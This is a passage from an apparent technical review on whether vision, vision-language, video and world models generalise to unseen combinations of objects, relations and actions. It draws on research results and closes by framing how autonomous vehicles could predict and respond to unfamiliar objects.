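A larger training set usually contains more combinations of properties as well as more examples of each combination. To separate the two, Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (*Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, 2024) trained models to answer questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Each of their 29 training sets left out one pair of properties, such as "rubber cylinder", from both the pictures and the questions.

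Increasing the training data for a model called LXMERT from 25,000 to 560,000 examples generally raised its accuracy, but the gap between familiar and missing pairs levelled off at 5 to 6 percentage points.

The number of pairs mattered more. Two materials and three shapes form only six pairs, so a model that never sees a rubber cylinder can learn how material and shape combine from only five others. Eight colours and three shapes form 24. The gap settled at 7 to 14 points for types of property that form six pairs, but was usually close to zero for those that form 16 or more. Colour might be easier to learn than material, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also varied the number of colour-shape pairs from four to 24. The gap was again larger when there were fewer pairs.

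Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, reached a similar conclusion with image classifiers. In one experiment, they quadrupled the number of training pictures, but accuracy was still 60 to 80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones.

That experiment was an extreme case, because each property had three values and each value appeared in only one training combination, as if every cube were red, every sphere blue and every cylinder green. A network can then name the shape from colour alone, and more pictures of the same three combinations can't correct this. The result shows that more data alone can fail to help, but not that it always fails.

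Networks did better when they had seen more of the possible combinations. Those that had seen less than a tenth did no better than guessing on the rest. Those that had seen between a quarter and three-quarters got about 60 to 80% right, and those that had seen more than three-quarters got more than 90% right on most of the collections.

If a driving model had to train on three-quarters of all combinations, covering 100 kinds of object and 20 actions would require filming 1,500 of the 2,000 pairs. But the fraction may fall as the number of objects and actions grows, since Redhardt and colleagues found that the number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks.

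Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations for each value are enough for a network to generalise to the rest if it encodes every picture as a sum of one vector for each property, and those vectors are sufficiently independent. The price of a blue cube can be predicted in the same way when colour and shape contribute to it separately. The networks came close to such an encoding only after training on most of the combinations, and large pretrained models partly had it. Using just two combinations for each value, the researchers could read some properties from CLIP or DINOv2 with more than 90% accuracy, but others much less accurately.

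A small vocabulary might greatly limit how well a robot carries out new commands. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) trained a robot on a third of the commands that its verbs, adjectives and nouns could form, then tested it on the rest. The robot carried out 85.1% of the new commands when it had six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, but only 29% when it had four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns. With the smaller vocabulary, it also trained on only 16 commands instead of 60, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety.

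A larger network isn't enough either. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) trained networks with about a million parameters to apply sequences of operations, such as "move up, then rotate", to shapes on a grid. The networks did well on familiar sequences but consistently failed on new ones, and larger versions weren't substantially better. This fits Redhardt and colleagues' results, in which size helped when the training tasks were varied enough.

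### What CLIP learned from the web

CLIP, a widely used type of model, learns from captioned pictures. It encodes pictures and captions as vectors, and training brings each picture's vector and its caption's vector closer together. Its training data are varied but uneven. Uselis and colleagues found that many plausible combinations, such as "tiny seat" or "melted apple", are rare or absent in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures.

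Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested several CLIP models on object combinations missing from the models' training data. From two standard sets of captioned photographs, they picked out the cases in which the training data included every object, but never all of them together. Given a caption, the models found the right photograph about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones. They did slightly worse at finding the caption for a photograph.

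How well the models did depended on how often each object had appeared separately. Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean of the frequencies, which for two objects is the square root of their product. If one object appears in a million training pictures and the other in 100, the geometric mean is:

√(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000

If one object appears in 1,000,000 pictures and another in 100, the ordinary average is 500,050, but the geometric mean is 10,000, the same as for two objects with 10,000 pictures each. The rare object therefore cancels most of the benefit of the common one. Collecting more data at random fixes this slowly because, according to earlier work that the researchers cite, CLIP needs exponentially more pictures of an object for each equal gain in accuracy. They recommend balancing how often objects occur instead.

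These results are encouraging for new combinations of objects, but they provide little evidence about relations. A search for "a tow truck and a pickup" can succeed by finding pictures that contain both, even if neither is towing the other. Wiedemer and colleagues use a search like this to explain their choice of formula.

More varied data can also make performance worse. For *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on similar amounts of data but different mixtures of photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles. They then tested the models on sketches of object types that most of the models had seen only in other styles.

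| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and several other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects on the list of possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects not on that list | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested kinds of object | 44.3% |

Adding other styles helped a great deal, but adding sketches of some listed objects and not others slightly reduced accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest the model learned a shortcut. A model that has seen sketches of cats but not dogs can treat "sketch" as a sign of "cat". Sketches of objects outside the list didn't encourage this mistake. A collection of road scenes could have the same fault if, for example, all its pictures of snow showed snowploughs.

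Even with the best of these mixtures, the models did worse than one trained on sketches of the tested objects. Variety didn't help at all on very simple drawings. The researchers found that the models processed these drawings differently from pictures in other styles, so little of what they had learned from those pictures carried over.

### Frontier models and spatial relations

CLIP only measures how well a caption fits a picture, whereas newer vision-language models can answer questions and reason in several steps. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes standing on a flat surface. The models judged statements about five relations: closer, taller, touching, between, and whether one object would fit through the gap between two others.

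Each relation has a visual cue that usually gives the right answer. For example, an object that looks wider than a gap is usually too wide to pass through it. In randomly arranged scenes, the cues for four of the relations were right 82 to 99% of the time. Dan chose the statements so that each cue was right exactly half the time, so a model that relied entirely on the cue would score 50%.

In one scene, a cube looked wider than the gap behind it (132 pixels versus 60) because it was nearer the camera. The cube was actually 1.12 units wide and the gap was 1.85, but all three models answered that the cube wouldn't fit.

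Across three levels of difficulty, the models' accuracy ranged from 76% to 86%. Accuracy was 18 to 37 percentage points higher when the cue was right than when it was wrong. Dan then gave the models more information about the 600 scenes and statements of medium difficulty.

| Input | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 85.7% | 78.5% | 81.7% |
| Picture and a map of the scene from above | 93% | 93% | 92% |
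| Picture and coordinates | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| Coordinates and exact definitions, without the picture | 99.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The models could therefore apply the relations almost perfectly once they had every object's position. Kapl and colleagues' much smaller network got almost a quarter of the questions wrong in its hardest test, even with a correct description of every object. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but for simple spatial relations, reasoning no longer seems to be the main obstacle for the largest models.

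The main difficulty was working out the layout from the picture. When Dan asked the models to draw an overhead map of each scene, they mostly ordered the objects correctly by distance but made the distances too short. GPT-5.5's maps were close to copies of the picture. Opus 5.5 corrected about 60% of the distortion, which is near what earlier studies found for people looking at real scenes. Dan didn't test people on the statements, so there is no human score to compare with the models' accuracy.

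The comparison between helpful and misleading cues has some flaws. In all the misleading "touching" scenes, another object hid the point of contact, and many of the misleading "between" scenes were borderline cases. Without these two relations, the difference in accuracy shrinks to between 7 and 29 points. The main test also used low reasoning effort. With high effort, GPT-5.5's accuracy on misleading "fits" statements rose from 33% to 57%. But the problem also appears in photographs, where the models lost 10 to 22 points when a usually reliable cue was wrong.

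A self-driving car with lidar measures distances directly, so it may avoid much of this problem. But unlike Dan's five relations, towing can't be determined from the positions and sizes of the objects, because a towed vehicle can be in the same position as one that is just following closely.

*SATURN* (2026) tests whether models can combine spatial relations from different viewpoints. For example, something on a driver's left may be on the right of the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.6%, no better than Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion parameters. Random guessing gives 18.8%.

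Size made little difference within the Qwen3-VL family, whose versions with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters scored 24.3%, 28.8% and 26.4%. The newer Qwen3.5-9B scored about twice as high as the largest of them, so something other than size must explain its advantage. It could be more data, more varied data or a better training method, but the scores aren't enough to tell which.

### Older models and human comparisons

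Tests of older models are less useful for judging current AI, but some include human scores or isolate a particular difficulty. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five vision-language models on 23 abstract patterns, such as "the two shapes are the same" or "the objects mirror one another". The models saw one to nine labelled examples of a pattern and then classified a new picture.

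People did significantly better than every model, although they worked under somewhat different conditions and received feedback after each answer. Both people and models did worse as the number of objects grew. With six objects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did better than guessing, but GPT-4V, GPT-4o and two open models did not.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the models have more trouble separating the objects than understanding the relations. They cite an earlier study in which models could solve visual puzzles when given the objects separately, but not reliably when the same objects appeared in one picture. Dan likewise found that reading the scene is harder for models than applying the relation.

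Fu and colleagues also used the image generator DALL-E 3 to draw familiar relations and their reversals, such as a tiger chasing a rabbit and a rabbit chasing a tiger. People judged that the pictures of reversed relations matched their descriptions less often. Reversal made a large difference for "chasing", "on" and "in", but almost none for "near" and "touching", which mean the same in both directions. The generator could evidently draw the objects but often gave them the wrong roles.

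In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) looked for the same weakness using only four shapes and the relations "left" and "right". They compared CLIP, ViLT (which processes a picture and its caption together) and a diffusion classifier (which uses an image generator to judge which caption fits best). They trained all three further on some combinations of shapes and relations, then tested them on others.

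The wrong captions in the easy options usually named the wrong shapes, while some in the hard options named the right shapes in the wrong arrangement, such as "cube right of sphere" instead of "cube left of sphere".

| Model | New left/right combinations, easy options | New left/right combinations, hard options |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 94.1% | 34.8% |
| ViLT | 65.0% | 25.5% |
| Diffusion classifier | 87.2% | 38.3% |

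With five hard options, guessing would have scored 20%. CLIP had apparently succeeded on the easy version by recognising the shapes. Its encodings of "cube left of sphere" and "sphere left of cube" were also very similar, which would make the two captions hard to tell apart.

Attaching colours to objects was easier for some of the models. With similarly hard options, ViLT identified 83.5% of new colour-shape combinations in pictures of two objects, the diffusion classifier 73.0%, and CLIP only 23.4%. A model can therefore attach properties to objects fairly well and still fail at relations.

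A follow-up, *Quantum Models with Multi-Stage Training for Compositional Concept Generalization* (Abbaszadeh, Moore and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the order of training matters. The team first trained a model on single shapes, then fixed what it had learned about them and trained only "left" and "right", which improved its performance on new combinations. The model, a simulated quantum circuit, had 426 trainable parameters, compared with 151 million for the version of CLIP they trained. But it used CLIP's picture encodings, so it still relied on large-scale training to recognise the shapes.

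### Faulty tests and misleading scores

Pearson and colleagues' results show how much a score can depend on the wrong answers a test offers. They also describe a worse problem in some benchmarks, where a model can find the right answer by comparing the captions and ignoring the picture. If the choice is between "a man riding a horse" and "a horse riding a man", the more common phrase is usually right. SugarCrepe was designed to remove such clues, but its correct captions are still statistically more likely than the wrong ones.

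A score can also look impressive if the reader doesn't know what a trivial strategy would achieve. In the simplest part of Berlot-Attwell and colleagues' test, over 93% of the combinations of model and missing pair scored above 75%, the score a program would get by always answering "no".

Other rules make models look worse than they are. In Dan's test, "between" meant that the middle object was within ten degrees of the line joining the other two. Many people would use the word more loosely, as the models did. When the models had only the coordinates, adding exact definitions raised their accuracy from 92–96% to 99–100%, so most of the earlier errors came from differences in what the words were taken to mean.

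Camposampiero and colleagues require every property to be right, which can have a similar effect. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of three properties, with independent errors, would score only 73% under this rule (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The rule makes sense if a car needs all three properties, but the low score doesn't mean the model has failed to learn them.

### Has the model really never seen it?

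To show that a model can handle new combinations, researchers have to know which combinations were in its training data. Outsiders usually can't check this for the largest models. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained small networks from scratch partly because the training data and design of large models are often secret.

Checking whether a combination of objects is new to a model is difficult even when the training data are public. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object as present in a training example only if the caption mentioned it and an image-tagging program found it in the picture. An object that was visible but not in the caption therefore counted as absent, so some "new" combinations may have been in the training pictures. When a combination had three objects, each pair could also have appeared together in training, since only the full set had to be new.

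Their method covers a list of 945 nouns for physical objects, and they say that actions are harder to identify reliably. The method could show whether tow trucks and pickups appear in the same pictures, but not whether any of those pickups were being towed facing backwards.

Information can also leak into training indirectly. In CLEVR-CoGenT, an older test of new colour-shape pairs, the training pictures left out certain pairs, but the training questions could still mention them. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues removed their test pairs from both the pictures and the questions, but LXMERT relied on an object detector trained on other pictures. That detector may already have encoded some information about the shapes and materials.

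Making new test pictures solves part of the problem. Fu and colleagues generated new pictures of their abstract patterns so that the models couldn't have seen them before. They also swapped the "yes" and "no" labels in a public set of photographs of people using objects. GPT-4V did equally well, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. But the photographs showed common activities such as riding a bicycle, which the model had almost certainly seen elsewhere.

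This uncertainty makes successes harder to interpret than failures. If a large model correctly describes a pickup under tow, it may have worked out the relation or may be relying on many similar pictures in its training data. If it fails to tell left from right with two simple shapes, unfamiliar objects are unlikely to be the reason. The reason for a correct answer matters to a passenger because a model that relies on similar pictures may fail on a later scene that resembles none of them.

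### Simulating rare scenes

Engineers can add combinations themselves instead of waiting for cameras to record them. In a driving simulator, they can show a pickup being towed forwards or backwards, at any angle, behind any vehicle, and they know exactly what each scene contains. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues' results suggest that, with 10,000 simulated towing scenes, it would probably be better to show 100 pairs of vehicles 100 times each than ten pairs 1,000 times each.

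Choosing the settings at random may still miss the scenes that matter. Dan found that several kinds of scene with a misleading cue almost never arose by chance, so he had to steer the program towards them. For instance, he placed a nearby gap side-on to the camera and a wider object farther away. Engineers generating traffic scenes would also have to search for settings that produce dangerous or confusing ones, since most random scenes would be ordinary.

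A varied synthetic collection can also miss combinations that a model is tested on. Wiedemer and colleagues studied a CLIP model trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of about 30 million artificial pictures designed to cover many combinations. The set lacked more of the combinations in the test photographs than the collections of real pictures did. The model still generalised like the others, doing better when the individual objects were common in its training data.

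Kempf and colleagues' sketches suggest a further risk. If a car's training data contain crashes and overturned trucks only in simulation, the network might learn to associate the simulator's slightly artificial look with danger and miss the same hazards on a real road. Training on simulated ordinary scenes too, and on as many real recordings of rare scenes as possible, should make this shortcut less useful.

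A simulator might have produced the Phoenix scene even if nobody had thought of it, as long as its designers had included towing, direction and wheel angle as separate settings. It could not produce a scene that depends on something they left out. For example, if every tow bar in the simulator is rigid, its scenes will never include what happens when a truck brakes while towing with a rope.

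## Can models recognise and predict actions an object was never seen to perform?

Most of the tests so far used single pictures, but any unforeseen action, such as a truck braking while towing with a rope, depends on how the scene changes over time. A system can name the action, as in "the van is rolling backwards", or predict where the object will be a second later. It can have either ability without the other. For example, it may correctly name "opening a drawer" but be unable to predict how far the drawer will slide, or it may extrapolate a van's position without having a word for rolling.

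### Familiar verbs with unfamiliar objects

Researchers usually test recognition with short videos, each labelled with a verb from a set V and an object from a set O. The training set contains every verb and every object, but only some of the pairs in V × O. The test set includes pairs left out of training, so it tests compositional generalisation with actions among the primitives. For example, a model might learn from videos of people opening drawers, opening boxes and closing boxes, and then have to recognise someone closing a drawer.

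Some earlier systems named actions without considering motion. *Zero-Shot Action Recognition from Diverse Object-Scene Compositions* (Bretti and Mettes, 2021) describes one that used no training videos. One network recognised the objects in a video's frames, another recognised the type of place, and the system chose the action whose name was closest in meaning to the objects and place combined. It got 38.5% right with 101 actions to choose from, compared with 33.5% when it used only objects. Adding information about places raised accuracy on rafting from 4.5% to 88.2%, since rafting happens on rivers, but lowered it on knitting from 47% to 22%, since people knit almost anywhere. Objects and places are useful cues, but they don't distinguish opening a drawer from closing it.

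In *Chop & Learn*, Saini, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied the results of actions. They filmed people cutting 20 kinds of fruit and vegetable in seven styles, and kept 25 combinations of food and state for testing. An image generator had to draw, for example, an apple in round slices after training on whole apples and sliced oranges. Before the generator had this training, a classifier recognised the right state in 27.9% of its pictures. The training method that scored best on state raised this to 81.4%, but the share with the right food fell from 73.1% to 67.8%. The test was fairly easy, because training always included the same food in a similar state, such as half-round slices instead of round ones.

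### Mistaking closing for opening

In *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how models fail on new verb-object pairs, using two video collections. Sth-com has 79,000 videos of people handling objects, with 161 verbs and 248 objects. EK100-com has 71,000 kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint, with 81 verbs and 216 objects. The videos cover 12.8% of the possible pairs in Sth-com and 7.5% in EK100-com.

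The table gives some of the most common errors that an existing system, C2C, made on new pairs.

| Action in the video | Error rate | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unfolding paper | 44.7% | Folding paper (80 of 140 errors) |
| Closing a drawer | 69.0% | Opening a drawer (31 of 60 errors) |
| Pretending to tear paper | 99.0% | Tearing paper a little |
| Putting down a knife | 80.8% | Taking a knife (81 of 340 errors) |

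Ahn and colleagues blame object-driven shortcuts, in which the model recognises the object and then gives a verb that often accompanied it in training. This explanation fits the drawer well, because "opening" was the most common verb for drawers. It fits the sheet of paper less well, because training showed people tearing paper more often than folding it, so the model must also have used some visual evidence. A half-folded sheet looks much the same whether someone is folding or unfolding it, so the model may have recognised the fold without using the order of the frames.

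A smaller experiment isolated the shortcut by always showing each of four verbs, such as "moving something up" and "moving something down", with the same one of four objects. When the pairs were swapped, a model built on CLIP still recognised most of the objects, but got fewer than 25% of the verbs right, the rate expected from guessing. A network without any pretraining behaved the same way, so the shortcut doesn't depend on what CLIP learned from the web. Another network learned objects faster than verbs even when trained on all 100 pairs of ten verbs and ten objects. One frame is often enough to recognise an object, but telling opening from closing takes several.

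The proposed remedy, RCORE, changes training in two ways. It pastes a still image of another object over the moving part of a video, so a video of someone closing a box can also serve as a rough example of closing a drawer. The model must score this new pair above common training pairs that share its verb or object. RCORE also plays videos backwards and penalises the model if its encoding of the verb stays similar. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between the forward and backward encodings was 0.92 for C2C and −0.79 with RCORE. A further penalty discourages the model from confidently naming a verb when the frames are in random order.

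The next table gives the percentage of videos for which the system named both the verb and the object correctly, first with C2C and then with RCORE.

| Collection | Vision model | New pairs | Familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sth-com | CLIP | 30.1 → 33.9 | 46.3 → 45.0 |
| Sth-com | InternVideo2 | 39.5 → 44.0 | 51.5 → 50.2 |
| EK100-com | CLIP | 21.6 → 28.4 | 42.7 → 39.7 |
| EK100-com | InternVideo2 | 30.3 → 37.3 | 47.3 → 41.0 |

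RCORE gained four to seven points on new pairs and lost one to six on familiar ones. Replacing CLIP with InternVideo2, which was trained on videos, added about nine points on new pairs even without RCORE. Size alone doesn't explain this gain, because a version of InternVideo2 with a vision component about 11 times larger scored only 35.0% on new pairs in Sth-com without RCORE and 38.4% with it.

These scores are far above chance, since the system chooses among nearly 40,000 pairs in Sth-com. Some of the errors are minor, such as calling a plastic bag a bag. RCORE's use of reversed videos suits some actions better than others. A backwards video of someone stirring soup still shows stirring, so the model shouldn't learn to encode it as something different. Ahn and colleagues tested only models that score every verb-object pair, not vision-language models that answer in words, so the results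 don't show how well the largest current models would do.

### Calculating a collision

Recognising that a van is rolling doesn't settle whether it will stop after a metre or reach the next junction. Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, introduced a network that learns to predict motion one small step at a time. It is an early graph network, with one learned function for every related pair of objects and another for every object:

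effect of i on j = f_R(oᵢ, oⱼ, r)

new velocity of j = f_O(oⱼ, sum of all effects on j, x)

Here oᵢ and oⱼ describe the two objects, including their positions, velocities and masses. The term r describes the relation's properties, such as the bounciness of a collision, and x describes outside influences such as gravity.

Suppose ball A has a mass of 1 kg and moves right at 3 m/s. It hits ball B, which has a mass of 2 kg and is standing still. If they bounce without losing energy, the push on each ball (its change in momentum) is:

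2 × (1 × 2)/(1 + 2) × (velocity of the other ball − its own velocity)

For B, this is 2 × 2/3 × (3 − 0) = 4, and for A it is 2 × 2/3 × (0 − 3) = −4. Dividing each push by the ball's mass gives the change in its velocity:

new velocity of A = 3 − 4/1 = −1 m/s

new velocity of B = 0 + 4/2 = 2 m/s

A bounces left at 1 m/s and B moves right at 2 m/s. Over the next millisecond, A moves 1 mm and B moves 2 mm, and the calculation starts again from their new positions. They are now moving apart, so the push is zero.

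The network learns without being given this formula. Training adjusts f_R and f_O until the network's predictions fit a million examples, each pairing a scene with the objects' velocities one step later. The effect the network learns to calculate is a list of 50 numbers, which needn't correspond to a push in any simple way.

A third ball adds more pairs but no new functions. If it isn't touching A or B, f_R should output no effect from it on either, and the sums stay the same. Battaglia and colleagues trained the network on scenes with six balls in a box. Its squared error on new scenes of this size was 0.0020, compared with 0.074 for the rule that every ball keeps its current velocity. An ordinary network that received all the data as one long list did hardly better than that rule, at 0.072.

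When the interaction network trained on six balls was tested on nine, its error rose to 0.0040. A network trained on nine balls had a lower error, 0.0019, and the constant-velocity rule had a much higher one, 0.084. With three balls, the network trained on six did as well as one trained on three. It had evidently learned much more about collisions than it could have by memorising six-ball scenes.

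### What the network has to be told

The simulator gave the interaction network every ball's mass. If the network were given a mass of 1 kg for B when the true mass is 2 kg, it would predict that A stops and B leaves at 3 m/s, but A would bounce back.

A system can sometimes infer an object's hidden mass from observed motion. If A rebounds at 1 m/s, B must have a mass of 2 kg to fit the formula. *Unsupervised Learning of Latent Physical Properties Using Perception-Prediction Networks* (2018) describes one interaction network that updates estimates of such properties as it observes motion, and another that uses the estimates to predict what happens next. But this approach relies on interactions that have already happened, whereas a car would ideally detect whether a box in the road was empty before hitting it.

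The effects of a new kind of force are harder to predict. In the box of balls, a ball touched something in less than 1% of the time steps, so the network learned that balls at a distance have no effect on each other. If two of the balls were magnets, the network would predict straight paths until they touched. Engineers could add magnetism as another type of relation, but they would also need examples to train f_R on its effects.

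Objects with goals pose a different difficulty. Two people can stand at the same kerb in the same posture, one waiting for a friend and the other about to cross. If their descriptions are identical, f_O must give the same prediction for both. Battaglia and colleagues' design can accept control signals as outside influences, but someone or something has to supply them.

The network also has to be given a list of objects instead of a picture. *Relational Neural Expectation Maximization* (van Steenkiste, Greff and colleagues, 2018) removed that requirement two years before slot attention appeared. Its system groups the pixels of a video into separate components, then uses a shared function to calculate how each component affects the others. The system learns without labels by predicting the next frame.

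After training on black-and-white videos of four bouncing balls, it also predicted scenes with six to eight balls much better than standard recurrent networks. It could follow balls behind an invisible curtain, and in one example it correctly predicted where a ball would reappear after a collision hidden by the curtain. Its predictions often failed when one component covered two balls. Training became unstable with more than about ten components, and complex backgrounds were a problem. These are serious obstacles on a busy street, but the experiment showed that a network could learn both the objects and some of their physics from pixels.

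### Video models and unseen combinations

Newer video generators usually have no separate functions for objects and relations. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained such models from scratch on simulated two-dimensional scenes to test whether they learn physical laws. The models had to generate the rest of each video from its first frame or first few frames.

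In the simplest scene, one ball moved at a constant speed. The largest model was trained on three million videos. Its average velocity error was 0.012 when the speed was within the training range, close to the 0.010 error from measurement alone. When the ball's speed or size was outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More data and larger models didn't reliably reduce it.

Models did better with new combinations of objects. In these scenes, a red ball and four other types of object fell and collided. Choosing four types from eight gives 70 possible sets. The researchers kept ten sets for testing, trained models on some of the others, and asked people whether the generated videos looked physically plausible.

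| Sets used in training | Implausible videos, familiar sets | Implausible videos, new sets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

All three models trained for the same number of steps, so the improvement didn't come from longer training. The larger collections contained both more videos and more combinations, and the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. Model size also mattered, since a smaller model trained on 60 sets produced implausible videos 24% of the time on new sets. But even the six-set collection showed every pair of types interacting, so the test sets were new groups of familiar pairs, which are less novel than a tow truck pulling something that no truck pulled in training.

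Other experiments came closer to testing an object with an unfamiliar motion. If every red ball in training moves slowly and every blue ball moves fast, a model given a fast red ball should keep it moving fast. Kang and colleagues found that when colour and speed conflicted in this way, the models kept the colour and changed the speed to match the training videos. Shape had even less influence than speed. After training on red balls and blue squares, the models turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares in all 1,400 tests.

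Kang and colleagues call this case-based generalisation, because the model imitates the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. The description doesn't fit every result. One model, trained on videos of a moving square beside a still ball and a moving ball beside a still square, correctly generated a video in which both moved. The models were also small, with at most 456 million parameters. But the conflict between colour and speed resembles the drawer example, where the object's identity also outweighed the motion in the video.

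The survey *World Models* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about more recent video generators, which reproduce regularities such as falling and colliding, although nothing forces their videos to obey physical laws. Impressive examples can also mislead. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the text prompt asked for a falling apple.

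### Learning habits instead of physics

A world model predicts how a scene will change, often after a specified action. Its training data usually come from people or machines pursuing a goal, so the model can confuse what they tended to do with what was possible. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, explain why. If π(a | s) is how often the agent took action a in state s, then the recorded data follow this rule:

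P(next state | s) = sum over actions a of P(next state | s, a) × π(a | s)

If the agent always took the same action in state s, that action has a probability of 1 and the sum has only one term. A model can then predict the next state perfectly from s alone. It doesn't have to learn what the action does, so it may ignore a different command later.

In practice, models seem to struggle with new combinations of familiar positions and movements. In a task called Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, so when the agent is far from the block, it nearly always moves towards it. Nam and colleagues took a model trained on recordings of this task and tested it on another in which the agent had to avoid the block. The physics was the same, and training had covered each position and each movement separately, but the model predicted the new combinations poorly.

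Nam and colleagues tested five world models on eight altered tasks of this kind and found consistent failures across them. They also tested simpler models that received the objects' true positions instead of pictures. These did worse on the altered tasks too, so errors in reading the picture can't fully explain the failures.

*H3-World* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a model that turns written commands into gameplay video. Of 135 valid combinations of a character movement and a camera movement, 83 occurred in training. The model correctly followed an unseen combination, walking forward and turning the camera, even when it started from a picture unlike its training data. This is a single example, not a success rate, and it was probably easy because a character's steps hardly depend on where the camera points, whereas pushing a block depends on where both the agent and the block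 are.

Newer benchmarks make it easier to find the source of such failures. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) separately tests new combinations of familiar actions, new combinations of familiar appearances, and both together. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) uses pictures from before and after each action to test new pairings of familiar verbs and objects.

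### Things that move by themselves

Collisions and falls mostly involve passive objects, which move because something else acts on them. *WorldModelBench* (2025) scores generated videos on five physical laws, the first of which is that objects don't move without external forces. This is a good test for passive objects such as bricks. A dog that gets up and runs obeys the same law, since the ground pushes on its feet, but no other object visibly sets it in motion. A model that predicts that everything at rest will stay still until something hits it would wrongly predict that the dog stays still.

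People can start, stop or turn within a step or two, depending on what they want and have noticed. A pedestrian who has seen an approaching car may wait, while one looking at a phone may not. Traffic lights and crossings help predict pedestrians' movements because most people know what they mean.

Animals don't know traffic rules, and a car can change their aims. A grazing deer may run from the noise, possibly into the road. A predictor trained mostly on people could still use the deer's current speed and direction, but its predictions shouldn't rely on the deer stopping at the kerb.

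A vehicle's motion depends on its driver's aims, but mechanical limits restrict where it can go. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s can brake at 8 m/s², accelerate at 3 m/s² and turn hard enough to accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². Whatever the driver wants, in one second the car will travel between 10 − ½ × 8 = 6 m and 10 + ½ × 3 = 11.5 m forwards, and move at most about 2 m to either side.

An object can also change from one kind to another. A parked car is passive until its driver pulls out. A towed pickup is passive, although it looks as if someone is driving it. A ball rolling into the road is also passive, but a child may be running after it.

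### Listing goals or limiting what is possible

A predictor can handle aims by listing possible goals and estimating the probability of each. Suppose it gives a person at the kerb a 95% chance of waiting and a 5% chance of crossing. The person then steps towards the road. If 2% of people who are waiting do this, and 80% of people who are about to cross, the new probability of crossing is:

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 68%

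One step has greatly changed the prediction, possibly in time for the car to respond. But if crossing isn't on the list, its probability starts at zero and stays there however many steps the person takes. This was one of the faults in Uber's software in Tempe. Longer lists are safer but take more computation, because people respond to one another and their goals have to be considered in combination. Five people with four possible goals each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The list also has to suit the object, and designers can't easily write one for a kind of object they have never considered.

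The alternative is to ignore goals and calculate everywhere the object could physically be. Suppose a person standing still can accelerate at 3 m/s² in any direction, up to 6 m/s. The table gives the area the predictor has to allow for.

| Time ahead | Farthest distance | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.5 m | 7 m² |
| 2 seconds | 6 m | 113 m² |
| 3 seconds | 12 m | 452 m² |

If the limits are right, the person can't leave this area, whatever they intend. The area therefore covers jaywalking even if nobody thought of it in advance. But it quickly becomes too large to be useful. A car travelling at 13 m/s (about 29 mph) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 2.2 seconds to stop, and in that time the person could run about 7 m. A predictor that treats every possible movement as equally serious would therefore raise an alarm about almost everyone on the pavement.

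Setting the limits also requires knowing something about the object. A person on a Onewheel may move faster than any limit the designers chose for pedestrians, so their real position could fall outside the supposedly safe area. For an object of unknown kind, designers would have to assume high limits and accept even larger areas. Learning the limits from recorded behaviour is risky for the reason Nam and colleagues describe. If pedestrians in the recordings nearly always stop at the kerb, a model may learn that they can't go further.

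Physical limits are most useful over short periods and for vehicles, while goals become more important over longer periods. A predictor can use both by assigning most of the probability to the listed goals and a small part, say 1%, to any other movement within the physical limits. If the object then does something that no listed goal allows, all of the probability moves to these other movements. The predictor can no longer predict a specific path, but the shift shows that the list of goals was incomplete, and the physical limits still define an area within which the object must be.

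## How should an agent act towards an object it cannot identify?

A car may be able to predict everywhere an object could be in two seconds without being able to decide whether to brake, steer round it or drive over it. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) makes the general point that predictive models can forecast what might happen but can't weigh one goal against another. When the object is unfamiliar, the agent has to weigh its goals with a poor description of the object and often very little time.

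### Detect, characterise, respond, learn

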